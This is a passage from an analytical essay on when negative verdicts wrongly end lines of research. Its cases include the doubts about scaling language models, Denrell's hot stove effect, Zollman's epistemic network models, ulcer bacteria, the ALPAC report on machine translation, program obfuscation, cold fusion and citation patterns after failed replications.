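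The advice that Kaplan and colleagues drew from the laws turned out to be partly wrong. They recommended using most of any extra computation for larger models. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and under their advice a hundred times the computation would mean 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, so a hundred times the computation would mean ten times as much of each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used roughly the same computation but had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory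 of deep learning, when a model has too little data for its size, "additional parameters are undertrained".

*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes the formula behind this correction, in which the loss is a fixed minimum plus one term that shrinks as parameters increase and another that shrinks as data increases. The formula predicts loss well enough for planning, but researchers have not agreed on a theory that explains it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the formula often fits worse than other methods. Its experiments also produced power laws from artificial data that contained none, so the regularity does not come simply from the statistics of language.

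### Whether anyone gave up

The bias-variance argument meets three of the four tests for premature closure. Research on neural networks was active in 1992, textbooks turned a claim about limited samples into a general rule, and large networks later learned visual tasks from raw pixels. The fourth test, that effort fell because of the argument, is difficult to show. The argument probably made the support vector machine more appealing, but that method had other attractions. Engineers could also accept the argument and still use a large network, by stopping training before it overfitted. In a face-recognition experiment of the mid-1990s, a network with 364 times as many parameters as training examples did better than smaller ones.

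The doubts about language models were not followed by a fall in effort, so they do not meet that test. Sevilla, Heim et al. (2022) found that the computation used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and that from late 2015 some companies trained models with 10 to 100 times more computation than the rest. It is hard to name any group that dropped a programme of larger models because of a published critique. Even Facebook, where Pesenti had worried about the cost, released a model as large as GPT-3 in May 2022.

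Many people expected little from scaling, though a few laboratories pursued it anyway. The essayist Gwern, an early believer, wrote in 2020 that the idea was "so unpopular" that few organisations would change course and an arms race was unlikely. Two years later Gwern recalled that the GPT-3 paper had met "no fanfare and much scoffing". These are one enthusiast's impressions, and Gwern also underestimated the response, since an arms race did follow. Low expectations still delayed the work. A team at the Chinese company Baidu published evidence of predictable scaling in 2017, but nobody acted on it at full scale until OpenAI spent the money to do so three years later.

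Pesenti's forecast is the easiest to check. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates that the cost of final training runs grew roughly threefold a year between 2009 and 2022, well short of tenfold. At that rate, a cost of seven figures in 2019 would reach nine figures in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that year that training GPT-4 had cost more than 100 million dollars. Costs climbed steeply, as Pesenti predicted, but companies paid more than he thought they would.

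### Walls announced in 2022 and 2024

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus pointed out that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, and that lower loss is not the same as comprehension. GPT-4, released a year later, scored 86% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which GPT-3 had scored 44%. Marcus's doubts about reliability held up better, since GPT-4 still produced confident false statements. The cost of improvement also remained a concern, and IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* called it "unsustainable".

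The claims of November 2024 deserve more weight because they came from inside the laboratories. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model was improving on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had worked on the 2012 ImageNet network, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. Altman replied that "there is no wall". OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its price was very high and its gains were modest, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers within months.

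Progress continued through other methods. In September 2024 OpenAI had introduced o1, a model that also learned by trial and error to work through problems in many steps before answering, and used more computation on each answer. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training computation than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put its effort into the later stages of training, where gains took less computation. It expected training computation to rise again with the next generation of models.

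Sutskever's claim therefore holds only in the narrow sense that larger pre-training runs were no longer the best use of additional money. This is compatible with the scaling laws, which had always predicted small returns. Readers who shortened his remark to "AI has hit a wall" were wrong about systems as a whole. The blogger's prediction after GPT-3 is harder to judge. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but their training included much more than additional text prediction.

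### The dispute in late 2026

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Using data to December 2025, Epoch calculated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. People were therefore announcing a wall during a period of faster progress on this measure. The index can overstate progress if developers train towards the benchmarks, and it does not separate the effect of scale from that of new training methods.

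Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about 725 billion dollars that year, 77% more than in 2025. Much of this money is for serving customers, so the total is weak evidence that the companies still expect large gains from bigger training runs.

Yann LeCun, whose group built the cheque-reading networks of the 1990s, still thinks language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy quoted him in September 2026. He argues that predicting text cannot teach a system how the physical world behaves. In January 2022 he predicted that no language model, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models were answering questions about this correctly. His example was poor, but rising benchmark scores do not settle his wider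 claim, because researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure a system's understanding of the physical world.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a narrower argument about the computation that training requires. Trial-and-error training once took up a tiny share of the computation behind each model, so developers could multiply it without adding much to the total. Once it uses as much computation as pre-training, each further increase adds substantially to the total, and Ord's estimates suggest that it yields less improvement than pre-training did. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The gains of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with his argument, which implies rapid progress while trial-and-error training is still a small share of the total.

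## Why a mistaken negative verdict often goes uncorrected

Researchers who overrate an approach keep trying it and lower their opinion when the results are poor, but those who underrate it stop trying it and so get no results that could raise their opinion. Doubts about larger language models were tested within a few years because some companies kept building them. American researchers' verdict on multilayer networks went untested for most of the 1970s because the groups that might have tested it had moved on to antennas and robots.

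### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) showed that ordinary learning from experience can lead people and organisations to avoid risk and resist change, because learners repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. Denrell and March called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Many writers had previously attributed this behaviour to the character or culture of the people and organisations involved.

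A simple learning rule is enough to produce the effect. A learner has an estimate of how good an option is, and after each trial moves it part of the way towards the result:

new estimate = old estimate + *b* × (result − old estimate)

The fraction *b* is between 0 and 1. If it equals 1 divided by the number of trials so far, the estimate is the average of all the results. When the learner does not try the option, there is no result, so the estimate does not change.

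Suppose an approach yields either 4 or 16 with equal probability, so its true average is 10. Many laboratories each run one trial, then decide how many more to run based on the result. Each laboratory averages its own results.

| Further trials after a 16 | Further trials after a 4 | Average estimate after a 16 | Average estimate after a 4 | Average over all laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
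| 3 | 1 | 11.5 | 7 | 9.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 11.5 | 4 | 7.75 |

In the second and third rows, the laboratories as a group underrate the approach even though no trial is biased and every laboratory calculates correctly. This happens because laboratories with poor early results collect too little further data to offset them. The third row is the case of the cat. The second is closer to science, where a discredited direction usually keeps a few adherents. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the negative bias remains in that case too. It also shows that most Bayesian learners, who weigh each result as probability theory requires, underestimate an option's value in this setting.

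The bias works against risky options, because an option that yields 10 every time cannot give a misleadingly bad first result. People who learn by experience therefore lean towards a safe option over a risky one. Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* separates this bias from people's tendency to rely on small samples. A small sample can make the first estimate wrong, and the hot stove effect then keeps it from being corrected. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias, but that slow learners also persist longer with options that really are poor.

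### Three failures in a row

A research attempt often simply works or fails. Suppose that 30% of attempts succeed in a good line of work, and 2% succeed through luck or error in a hopeless one. Before anyone tries it, a line is equally likely to be good or hopeless. The field drops a line if the first three attempts all fail.

1. A good line fails three times with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%.
2. A hopeless line fails three times with probability 0.98³, or 94.1%.
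3. The two kinds are equally common, so the share of good lines among the dropped ones is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.941), or 26.7%.

The rule is reasonable, since it removes nearly all the hopeless lines after three attempts each, and anyone who looks at a dropped line is right to think it probably hopeless. But the 26.7% chance that a dropped line is good never changes, because nobody makes a fourth attempt. Retrying 100 dropped lines three times each would take 300 attempts, and about 18 of the roughly 27 good lines would succeed at least once, along with about four of the hopeless ones.

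If ten groups each make their own three attempts and ignore one another's results, all ten drop a good line only if thirty attempts fail in a row, which has a probability of about 0.00002. But a hopeless line then takes thirty attempts instead of three, and 45% of hopeless lines give at least one group a lucky success and a reason to carry on.

| Rule for dropping a line | Good lines dropped | Hopeless lines dropped | Good lines among the dropped | Attempts before dropping |
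|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared record, three failures | 34.3% | 94.1% | 26.7% | 3 |
| One shared record, ten failures | 2.8% | 81.7% | 3.3% | 10 |
| Ten groups, three failures each | 0.002% | 54.5% | 0.004% | 30 |

Ten groups that shared everything but did not give up before the thirtieth failure would lose as few good lines of research as the separate groups in the last row. Separate judgement helps here because it makes the field try more often.

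The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that all ten groups share a flaw that makes every attempt fail, such as an instrument that cannot detect the effect or computers that are too small. The probability that they all drop a good line of research then rises from 0.002% to about 20%, and further attempts with the same equipment will not bring it below 20%.

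### Why nobody goes back

One group bears the effort of retrying a dropped line, but a success is useful to everyone. In the example, three more attempts have a 17.5% chance of reviving a good line, so a group considering only its own benefit should retry only if a revived line is worth more to it than about 17 attempts. If ten groups would benefit equally, the field as a whole gains once the line is worth about 1.7 attempts to each of them. Between those values, each group does best to wait for another to go first.

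Easy communication strengthens the temptation to leave experiments to others. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) analyses a model in which people choose whether to experiment and see the results of those they are connected to. The better connected people are, the fewer of them experiment, because they expect to learn from someone else. Existing knowledge then spreads faster, but the group may produce less new knowledge, and its members become more alike. In the model, the loss is smaller for a large group, because part of it comes from having so few experimenters that one fewer makes a noticeable difference.

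Outsiders also tend to see other researchers' decisions but not the evidence behind them. Zollman (2025) illustrates the danger in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of models of how beliefs spread. In the example, a bag holds either twice as many red marbles as blue or twice as many blue as red. One after another, people draw three marbles in private, put them back and announce which colour they think is more common. The first three people all say red, but the fourth has drawn two blues and a red.

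The first person must have drawn mostly red. The second would have said red even after drawing two blues, because the first announcement outweighs that slight lead. The second announcement therefore rules out only a draw of three blues, and so does the third. The fourth person should still say red despite a draw that favours blue, so the fifth learns very little from that announcement. If the first three announcements were independent, they would favour red by about 23 to 1. Because earlier announcements influenced later ones, the odds are only about 5 to 1. A student who counts how many groups have left a research direction, without knowing why each left, can make the same mistake of treating their decisions as independent.

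Experiments with paid volunteers broadly confirm that groups waste information in this way. Some volunteers trust their own draw over the announcements, which makes their guesses worse on average but gives new evidence to those who guess after them. Zollman also describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which people pass on a correction only if they had taken up the false claim, so the correction spreads less widely than the claim did.

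### A model in which hearing less helps

In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) asked whether communication itself could cause a field to abandon a research direction too early. Zollman adapted a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal had used to study learning among neighbours.

1. Doctors can treat a disease with an old drug, which everyone knows to work half the time, or with a new one. The new drug works in 50.1% of cases, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
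2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, and prescribes it if that belief is above one half.
3. In each round, every doctor treats 1,000 patients with the drug she prefers.
4. She sees her own results and those of the doctors she is linked to, and revises her belief by Bayes's rule.
5. The run ends when all the doctors use the old drug or all are nearly certain that the new one is better.

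Suppose doctors wrongly conclude that a new drug is worse than an old one whose success rate is already known. If they all switch to the old drug, its results add no information, and they get no more evidence about the new drug, so the mistake is permanent.

Bad luck can easily cause this. If the new drug cures *k* patients out of 1,000, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds that it is the better drug by (0.501/0.499) raised to the power 2*k* − 1,000. With 490 cures, the multiplier is 0.92, so a doctor who was 51% confident in the new drug drops to 49% and switches to the old one. About a quarter of batches of 1,000 patients turn out at least this badly, even though the new drug is better.

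The batch's effect depends on which doctors see it. In a *complete network*, where every doctor sees every result, all those with a weak preference for the new drug may abandon it together. In a ring, where each doctor sees only the results of two neighbours, the doctors on the far side keep prescribing it, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it. Zollman compared rings, complete networks and wheels (rings with one doctor in the middle linked to all the rest), each with three to ten doctors. He also tried every possible network of six. With more links, the doctors agreed sooner but were less likely to agree on the better drug.

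In a 2010 version, he let the doctors consider any success rate for either drug. Strong initial opinions protected the better drug much as sparse links did, because a stubborn doctor does not change drugs after one batch of bad results. Combining the two was harmful, since doctors who were both stubborn and sparsely linked often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. The best communities in these models disagree long enough to test both drugs and then reach agreement.

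### How narrow the effect is

Other philosophers quickly cited the model as a reason to think scientists might do better by communicating less. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran it with many other settings, at least 10,000 times each, and compared the ring with the complete network.

The ring's advantage shrank quickly as the new drug improved, because misleading batches became rarer. With ten doctors and batches of 1,000, the advantage was under 2% when the drug worked in 51% of cases, and zero from 52.5% upwards. At a true rate of 50.1%, about 46% of batches contain fewer than 500 cures and so wrongly suggest that the drug works less than half the time. That share falls to about 25% at 51% and about 5% at 52.5%.

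Larger groups also need the ring's protection less. With 100 doctors and the original rate of 50.1%, the ring reached the right answer in every run and the complete network in 99.12% of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20. Waiting about a hundred times as long to avoid fewer than one mistake in a hundred runs is rarely worthwhile. However, the ring's advantage grew when each doctor treated fewer patients per round, because small batches give misleading results more often.

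Less communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, each collects little data at a time, and the two methods are nearly equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that, in those conditions, hiding data is an odd response to a shortage of it. They prefer to have some researchers keep trying the less promising method, or to have a rule that nobody judges a method before a set amount of data has been collected. The second remedy made the shared record safer in the example of the three failures.

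In a related model that supports the first remedy, Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman gave each agent a fixed chance of trying the option that looked worse. The ring did better when that chance was low, but the complete network did better when it was high, because someone was always testing the neglected option and everyone heard the result. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both differences faded as the problem became easier.

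Sparse communication can keep a community from correcting a mistake. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) simulated communities with fixed links and communities whose links change over time. Communities agreed on the wrong answer in only a few runs, all on the harder problems and in the complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone else. But when the links were fixed and so sparse that some groups were cut off from the rest, those groups could not change their minds, and the community as a whole never reached the right answer.

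Zollman now accepts that the benefit of limiting communication depends on the difficulty of the problem, and that structuring a community to preserve disagreement delays consensus and can divide the community into hostile camps. He adds that in several laboratory experiments, volunteers searching for good solutions among many possibilities sometimes did better as a group when they saw less of each other's work. The effect is therefore not limited to one model. Nobody has shown that a real research field falls in the narrow range of conditions where the effect matters, though a young field with a few groups, small experiments and two approaches that perform about equally well would be a plausible candidate.

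### Palmer's biopsies

Zollman's historical example was Eddy Palmer's 1954 study, which found no bacteria in the stomach. Zollman argued that each doctor who read this large and careful study had good reason to drop the bacterial hypothesis, and he did not accuse Palmer or his readers of bad practice. But because all the doctors read it, nobody was left to find the mistake, and he wrote that in hindsight the study was "too influential".

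Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* identifies Palmer's unsuitable stain as haematoxylin and eosin, a pair of dyes that show tissue structure very well, though some retellings name the Gram stain instead. Warren and Marshall used silver, which makes the spiral bacteria show up well. A single unsuitable method could spoil all 1,180 of Palmer's biopsies, so they were not independent attempts to find the bacteria.

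Freedberg and Barron's 1940 paper had already reported spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and stressed the need for a silver stain to detect them. Šešelja and Straßer conclude that the bacterial hypothesis was still worth pursuing after Palmer's 1954 study, since its supporters could answer the main objection and had many open questions to work on. Unlike Zollman, they think information about the stain spread too poorly among ulcer researchers.

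From 1958, the Greek doctor John Lykoudis treated ulcer patients with antibiotics, apparently with great success. He could not publish his results or persuade the authorities to accept the treatment, and they eventually fined him. His evidence might have corrected the verdict, but few specialists saw it, and to those who did it must have looked weak beside Palmer's 1,180 cases.

Palmer's study probably did not stop much work, since the counts by Radomski and colleagues suggest that interest in bacteria had already faded. Researchers still reported bacteria in the stomach in 1960 and 1966, but like most of their predecessors, they did not think the bacteria caused disease.

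The earlier history looks more like the hot stove effect. Just after 1900, a researcher named Turck blamed ulcers on a common gut bacterium, but others could not reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow then blamed streptococci that spread through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils, and advised surgeons to remove the source. Others could not reproduce his results either, and the surgery was dangerous and impractical. These failures were evidence against two particular microbes, and Rosenow's theory placed the source of infection outside the stomach. Yet hardly anyone went on to look for a third microbe. Meanwhile, treatments that reduced stomach acid gave quick and visible relief, so doctors kept choosing them and learning more about acid.

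Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will find a better example of harm from too much communication. A widely read mistake reaches more potential critics as well as more believers. The other well-known neglected ideas they considered, Mendel's genetics and Wegener's continental drift, were not held back by too much communication. The mechanism may still be real, but without a clear historical example, Zollman's model shows only what could happen.

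By 1978 specialists were openly saying that acid treatments controlled ulcers without curing them, since the symptoms came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. The next year Warren, a hospital pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed the spiral bacteria in stomach samples. He and Marshall published the finding in 1983 and 1984 and met with disbelief. Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. They received the Nobel Prize in 2005. Warren did not need to believe the bacterial hypothesis or win a grant for it to find the evidence, because his job was to examine stomach samples, whatever anyone thought about the cause of ulcers.

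## How often negative results close a line of work, and how often wrongly

Historians have studied the bacterial theory of ulcers and the perceptron closely because both ideas came back. Hardly anyone writes about lines of work that a negative result permanently ended, so famous cases cannot show how often negative results mislead a field.

Suppose that negative results close 200 lines of research and that 10 of these closures are mistaken, a rate of 5%. If historians write about 8 of the 10 mistaken closures and 4 of the 190 correct ones, their readers see 12 cases and conclude that two-thirds of closures are mistaken. By contrast, even a complete count of reopened lines would understate the rate, because a good line that nobody reopens looks like a correct closure.

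To measure the rate, someone would need:

1. a list of negative results drawn up without regard to what happened afterwards, such as every critical report that a funding agency commissioned in a given decade;
2. a record of the effort on each line before and after;
3. an estimate of what the effort would have been otherwise, from similar lines that the result did not touch;
4. new attempts at a random sample of the dropped lines;
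5. a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a later success belongs to the same line.

Nobody appears to have retried a random sample of closed lines in any field to estimate how many were closed wrongly. The retries would be the most expensive part of such a study, and a modest number would settle little. If a funder retried 100 randomly chosen lines and five worked, the true success rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. Several studies measure how effort or attention changes after bad news, and individual cases show how hard it can be to decide whether a later success belongs to the old line.

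### Machine translation after 1966

In the 1950s the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation began funding research on translating Russian by computer. In October 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and in April 1964 the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) covers the demand for translation, its price and its quality. The report's main evidence includes a reading test that compared machine translations from the Air Force's system with human translations of the same documents.

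| Version read | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected by an editor | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected by an editor | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The corrected output cost the Air Force about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, against $33 for contract translators. A government translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words and delivered 50 pages in 15 days, while the Air Force system took an average of 109 days to process a document. There was also no shortage of translators, since the government service had about 4,000 under contract and used some 300 in a typical month.

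The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It used "machine translation" to mean useful text produced without human editing, and it considered only the needs of the US government, chiefly for Russian. It did not claim the goal was impossible. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, and the committee thought it wise to press on "in the name of science". Pierce suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language by computer. According to a letter at the front of the report, he did so because of a fear that the report, "read in isolation", might end support for that subject too.

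Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years and persuaded the public and other scientists that the field was hopeless. He adds that an interest in the subject became "something to keep quiet about".

It is less clear how much of the decline the report caused. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and the Georgetown University project, whose system the committee criticised, had received no funding after 1963. Two members of the committee had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned. When Nelson (1967) described the report's reception in *Science*, only a few American institutions still had projects. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975, and work also continued in Europe and Japan. As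 with the perceptron, much of the decline came before the influential publication. But the report probably had more effect than the 1969 book, because it was commissioned by the agencies that had paid for the research.

Hutchins also finds faults in the committee's evidence. The committee printed output from four systems as typical without mentioning that two of them were experimental prototypes. It also compared their output unfavourably with sentences from a 1954 demonstration system built to handle only a small, chosen set of sentences. The widely repeated figure of $20 million for ten years of research includes computer equipment and work only loosely connected with translation, and Hutchins puts the real sum nearer $12–13 million. He still thinks the committee was right about the poor quality and the poor return.

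Machine translation later succeeded in two ways. The old approach, in which people write dictionaries and grammar rules for the computer, became useful without changing in principle. Peter Toma had left the Georgetown project in 1962 to start a company, and his program produced one of the four samples that ALPAC cited as unsatisfactory. He developed it into Systran, which the Air Force adopted in 1970 and the European Commission in 1976. From 1997 the free website Babel Fish used Systran to translate web pages, and millions of people read the unedited results.

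Raw machine output was cheap to produce but took longer to read, and Hutchins reports the committee's estimate that human translation became cheaper once a document had more than 20 readers. By that estimate, machine translation could be the cheaper choice for a web page translated on request for one reader. The committee did not consider such uses because nobody in its survey needed them.

High-quality machine translation came from programs that learned from translated text. In the late 1980s a group at IBM trained a statistical program on the English and French records of the Canadian parliament, and from 2016 Google and others switched to neural networks trained on large collections of translated text. Warren Weaver, a mathematician and foundation official, had proposed statistical methods in 1949, but computers were then far too weak and almost no translated text existed in machine-readable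 form. More American funding for rule-writing in the 1970s would probably not have produced these methods much sooner.

Machine translation therefore meets the four tests for premature closure, although it is uncertain how much the report contributed to the decline. Research was active, readers applied a judgement about one market in one decade to machine translation as a whole, and rule-based research later produced something useful. The loss was mostly American and probably modest, since the largest gains depended on computers and data that were not yet available.

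### Program obfuscation after 2001

A company may want to distribute a program without revealing how it works or what secret keys it contains. An *obfuscator* rewrites a program so that it behaves the same way but nobody can understand it. Programmers had various methods for doing this, but other programmers kept defeating them. Cryptographers wanted a definition precise enough for proofs, and the most natural one compares the rewritten program to a sealed box. Anyone who has the program should learn only what they could learn by feeding it inputs and reading the outputs.

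Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper that they first presented in 2001, prove that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The central idea needs two small programs:

1. A *vault* contains a long random password and a long random secret. It outputs the secret if its input is the password, and 0 otherwise.
2. A *checker* contains the same password and secret. Its input is another program, which it runs on the password. It outputs 1 if the result is the secret, and 0 otherwise.
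3. Someone who has the vault's code, however scrambled, can feed it to the checker and get 1.
4. Someone who has only two sealed boxes cannot. They will never guess the password, so the vault always gives them 0, and they have no code to feed to the checker. They cannot even distinguish the vault from a program that always outputs 0.

Someone with the code can therefore learn something that the sealed boxes hide. Scrambling the code does not prevent this, because the checker works on any vault that behaves correctly. Further steps in the proof combine the two programs into one that reveals its entire source code.

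Barak and colleagues called their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and wrote that it might still be possible to make programs unintelligible in some other precise sense. They proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, as when one computes 2 × *x* and the other *x* + *x*, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Their "very slight" hope of achieving this rested on a method far too slow to use. The method replaces a program with the alphabetically first program of the same size that behaves identically, so two equivalent programs become the same program.

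Their result caused some confusion, which Barak tried to clear up in an informal essay. He argued that anyone who wanted obfuscation with well-defined security now needed a new definition, weak enough to avoid the counterexample but strong enough to be useful. Few people pursued the weaker goal, partly because it seemed too weak to be useful and nobody knew how to achieve it. The 2010 version of the paper lists nine later papers on the theory of obfuscation, most of which concern special cases or other definitions.

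In 2013 Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and four colleagues published the first plausible construction of the weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, for general programs. One of them, Amit Sahai, had also co-written the impossibility proof. Researchers then found that the weaker form could do much of what they had wanted from the strong one. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) reports that more than a hundred papers had used it. But every earlier construction relied on the difficulty of some new mathematical problem invented for the purpose, and a dozen papers had helped break several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai relied instead on four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons.

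Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020) reports that when Aayush Jain described this work in Japan in 2018, a puzzled listener said, "But I thought iO doesn't exist?" The listener may have been thinking of the 2001 theorem, which does not cover the weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), or of the broken constructions, which were a good reason for doubt.

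The success is still theoretical. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* quotes Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as calling the running times "literally galactic". With cautious settings, some schemes would take longer to run than the lifetime of the universe. It is also unknown whether a secure version could withstand quantum computers. Lattices are the usual basis for resisting quantum attacks, but the lattice-based candidates depend on new assumptions, and Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) note that many of these are known to be broken.

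By the four tests, obfuscation is a weaker case than machine translation. Barak and colleagues wrote that there had been little theoretical work on the subject before theirs, so there was hardly any research that could decline. Their paper started the theory, and the evidence that it may also have discouraged people is that the field grew slowly for the next decade. The later success was with indistinguishability obfuscation, a different goal, and virtual black-box obfuscation remains impossible for programs in general.

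Still, researchers revived some of the old goals using the weaker form. Barak and colleagues had suggested using the strong form to turn a cipher with one shared secret key into a *public-key* system, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only one person can read it. They had shown that this fails for some specially constructed ciphers. In 2013 Sahai and Brent Waters achieved it with the weaker form by designing a suitable cipher. The 2001 result showed that no method can turn every program into a sealed box, but a reader who concluded then that software cannot hide secrets was wrong.

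### Two closures that have held up

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that a palladium electrode in heavy water gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain, and attributed the heat to nuclear fusion at room temperature. Laboratories around the world tried to reproduce the effect, and most failed within months. In November a US Department of Energy panel advised against a special programme but favoured modest support for well-designed experiments.

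Like ALPAC, the panel could not prove that the approach would never work, but in this case other people tried again. Japan's trade ministry spent about $20 million on cold fusion before giving up in 1997. The Department of Energy reviewed the evidence again in 2004 and reached much the same conclusion. From 2015 Google spent around $10 million funding about thirty researchers at several institutions, who reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no sign of the effect. They added that they had not tested every version of the claim, because palladium packed very densely with deuterium (heavy hydrogen), which some believers consider essential, was extremely difficult to produce and maintain.

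Some of the same researchers reported in 2025 that loading palladium with deuterium raised the fusion rate by about 15% when they bombarded the metal with deuterium ions. Physicists already knew that such bombardment causes fusion, and the device consumed far more energy than it released. The result is a useful by-product of the retesting but does not support the 1989 claim.

In the 1990s doctors gave tens of thousands of women with breast cancer doses of chemotherapy high enough to destroy their bone marrow, then restored the marrow with cells stored beforehand. The treatment had looked promising in non-randomised comparisons. In May 1999 researchers reported the results of five randomised trials, four of which found no clear survival benefit. The fifth, from South Africa, reported a large benefit, but an audit the following year exposed it as fraudulent. Use of the treatment then fell sharply.

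Research on high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer did not stop at once after the negative results, so doctors can check whether abandoning it was right. In 2011 Donald Berry and colleagues pooled 15 randomised trials with 6,210 patients whose cancer had a high risk of returning. Women who received the high doses died at a rate about 6% lower than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The treatment may have a small benefit, but it is unlikely to reduce the death rate by more than about 13%. A treatment this toxic and expensive would have needed a much larger effect to be worth using.

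Researchers retested cold fusion and high-dose chemotherapy because cheap energy and women's lives were at stake. Most abandoned lines of research get no such attention, so these cases cannot show how often closure is justified.

### What researchers do after bad news

Studies of ordinary scientific papers suggest that researchers usually carry on with a line of work after a negative result. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, used three large projects that repeated experiments from leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated, and the gap did not change after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations of the failed papers mentioned the failure.

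A comparison of this kind might miss a small effect, because surprising papers may attract attention for other reasons. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), Paul von Hippel addressed this by following 98 psychology articles from 2008, all of which had replication attempts published in 2015. He estimated that a failed replication cut citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

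Hardwicke and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, tracked citations of four prominent psychology findings after multi-laboratory replications had contradicted them. Favourable citations fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Most articles that cited an original study did not cite the replication. Among those that cited both and still favoured the original, about half explicitly defended it, so a minority of researchers did weigh the replication evidence and disagree with it.

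However, an author may cite a finding as background long after giving up experiments on it. These studies therefore show that failed replications do little damage to a paper's reputation, but the studies may understate the effect on what people work on. They also concern individual findings, which can fail without discrediting a whole approach.

Retractions also affect related research. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman, Krieger and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 1,100 retracted life-science articles and used measures of similarity to identify earlier articles on closely related topics. Although these related articles were not at fault, their citations fell by 5% to 10% relative to similar articles elsewhere, and the decline lasted. New articles and funding in the affected fields also declined.

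The fall was larger when the retraction involved fraud than when it involved an honest mistake. This is some evidence of overreaction, because fraud mainly discredits one person's data, whereas an honest mistake, such as a contaminated sample or a faulty technique, may well have affected other laboratories in the field. Azoulay and colleagues think scientists avoided the fields partly to protect their own reputations, but could not rule out that scientists were learning that the fields had weak foundations.

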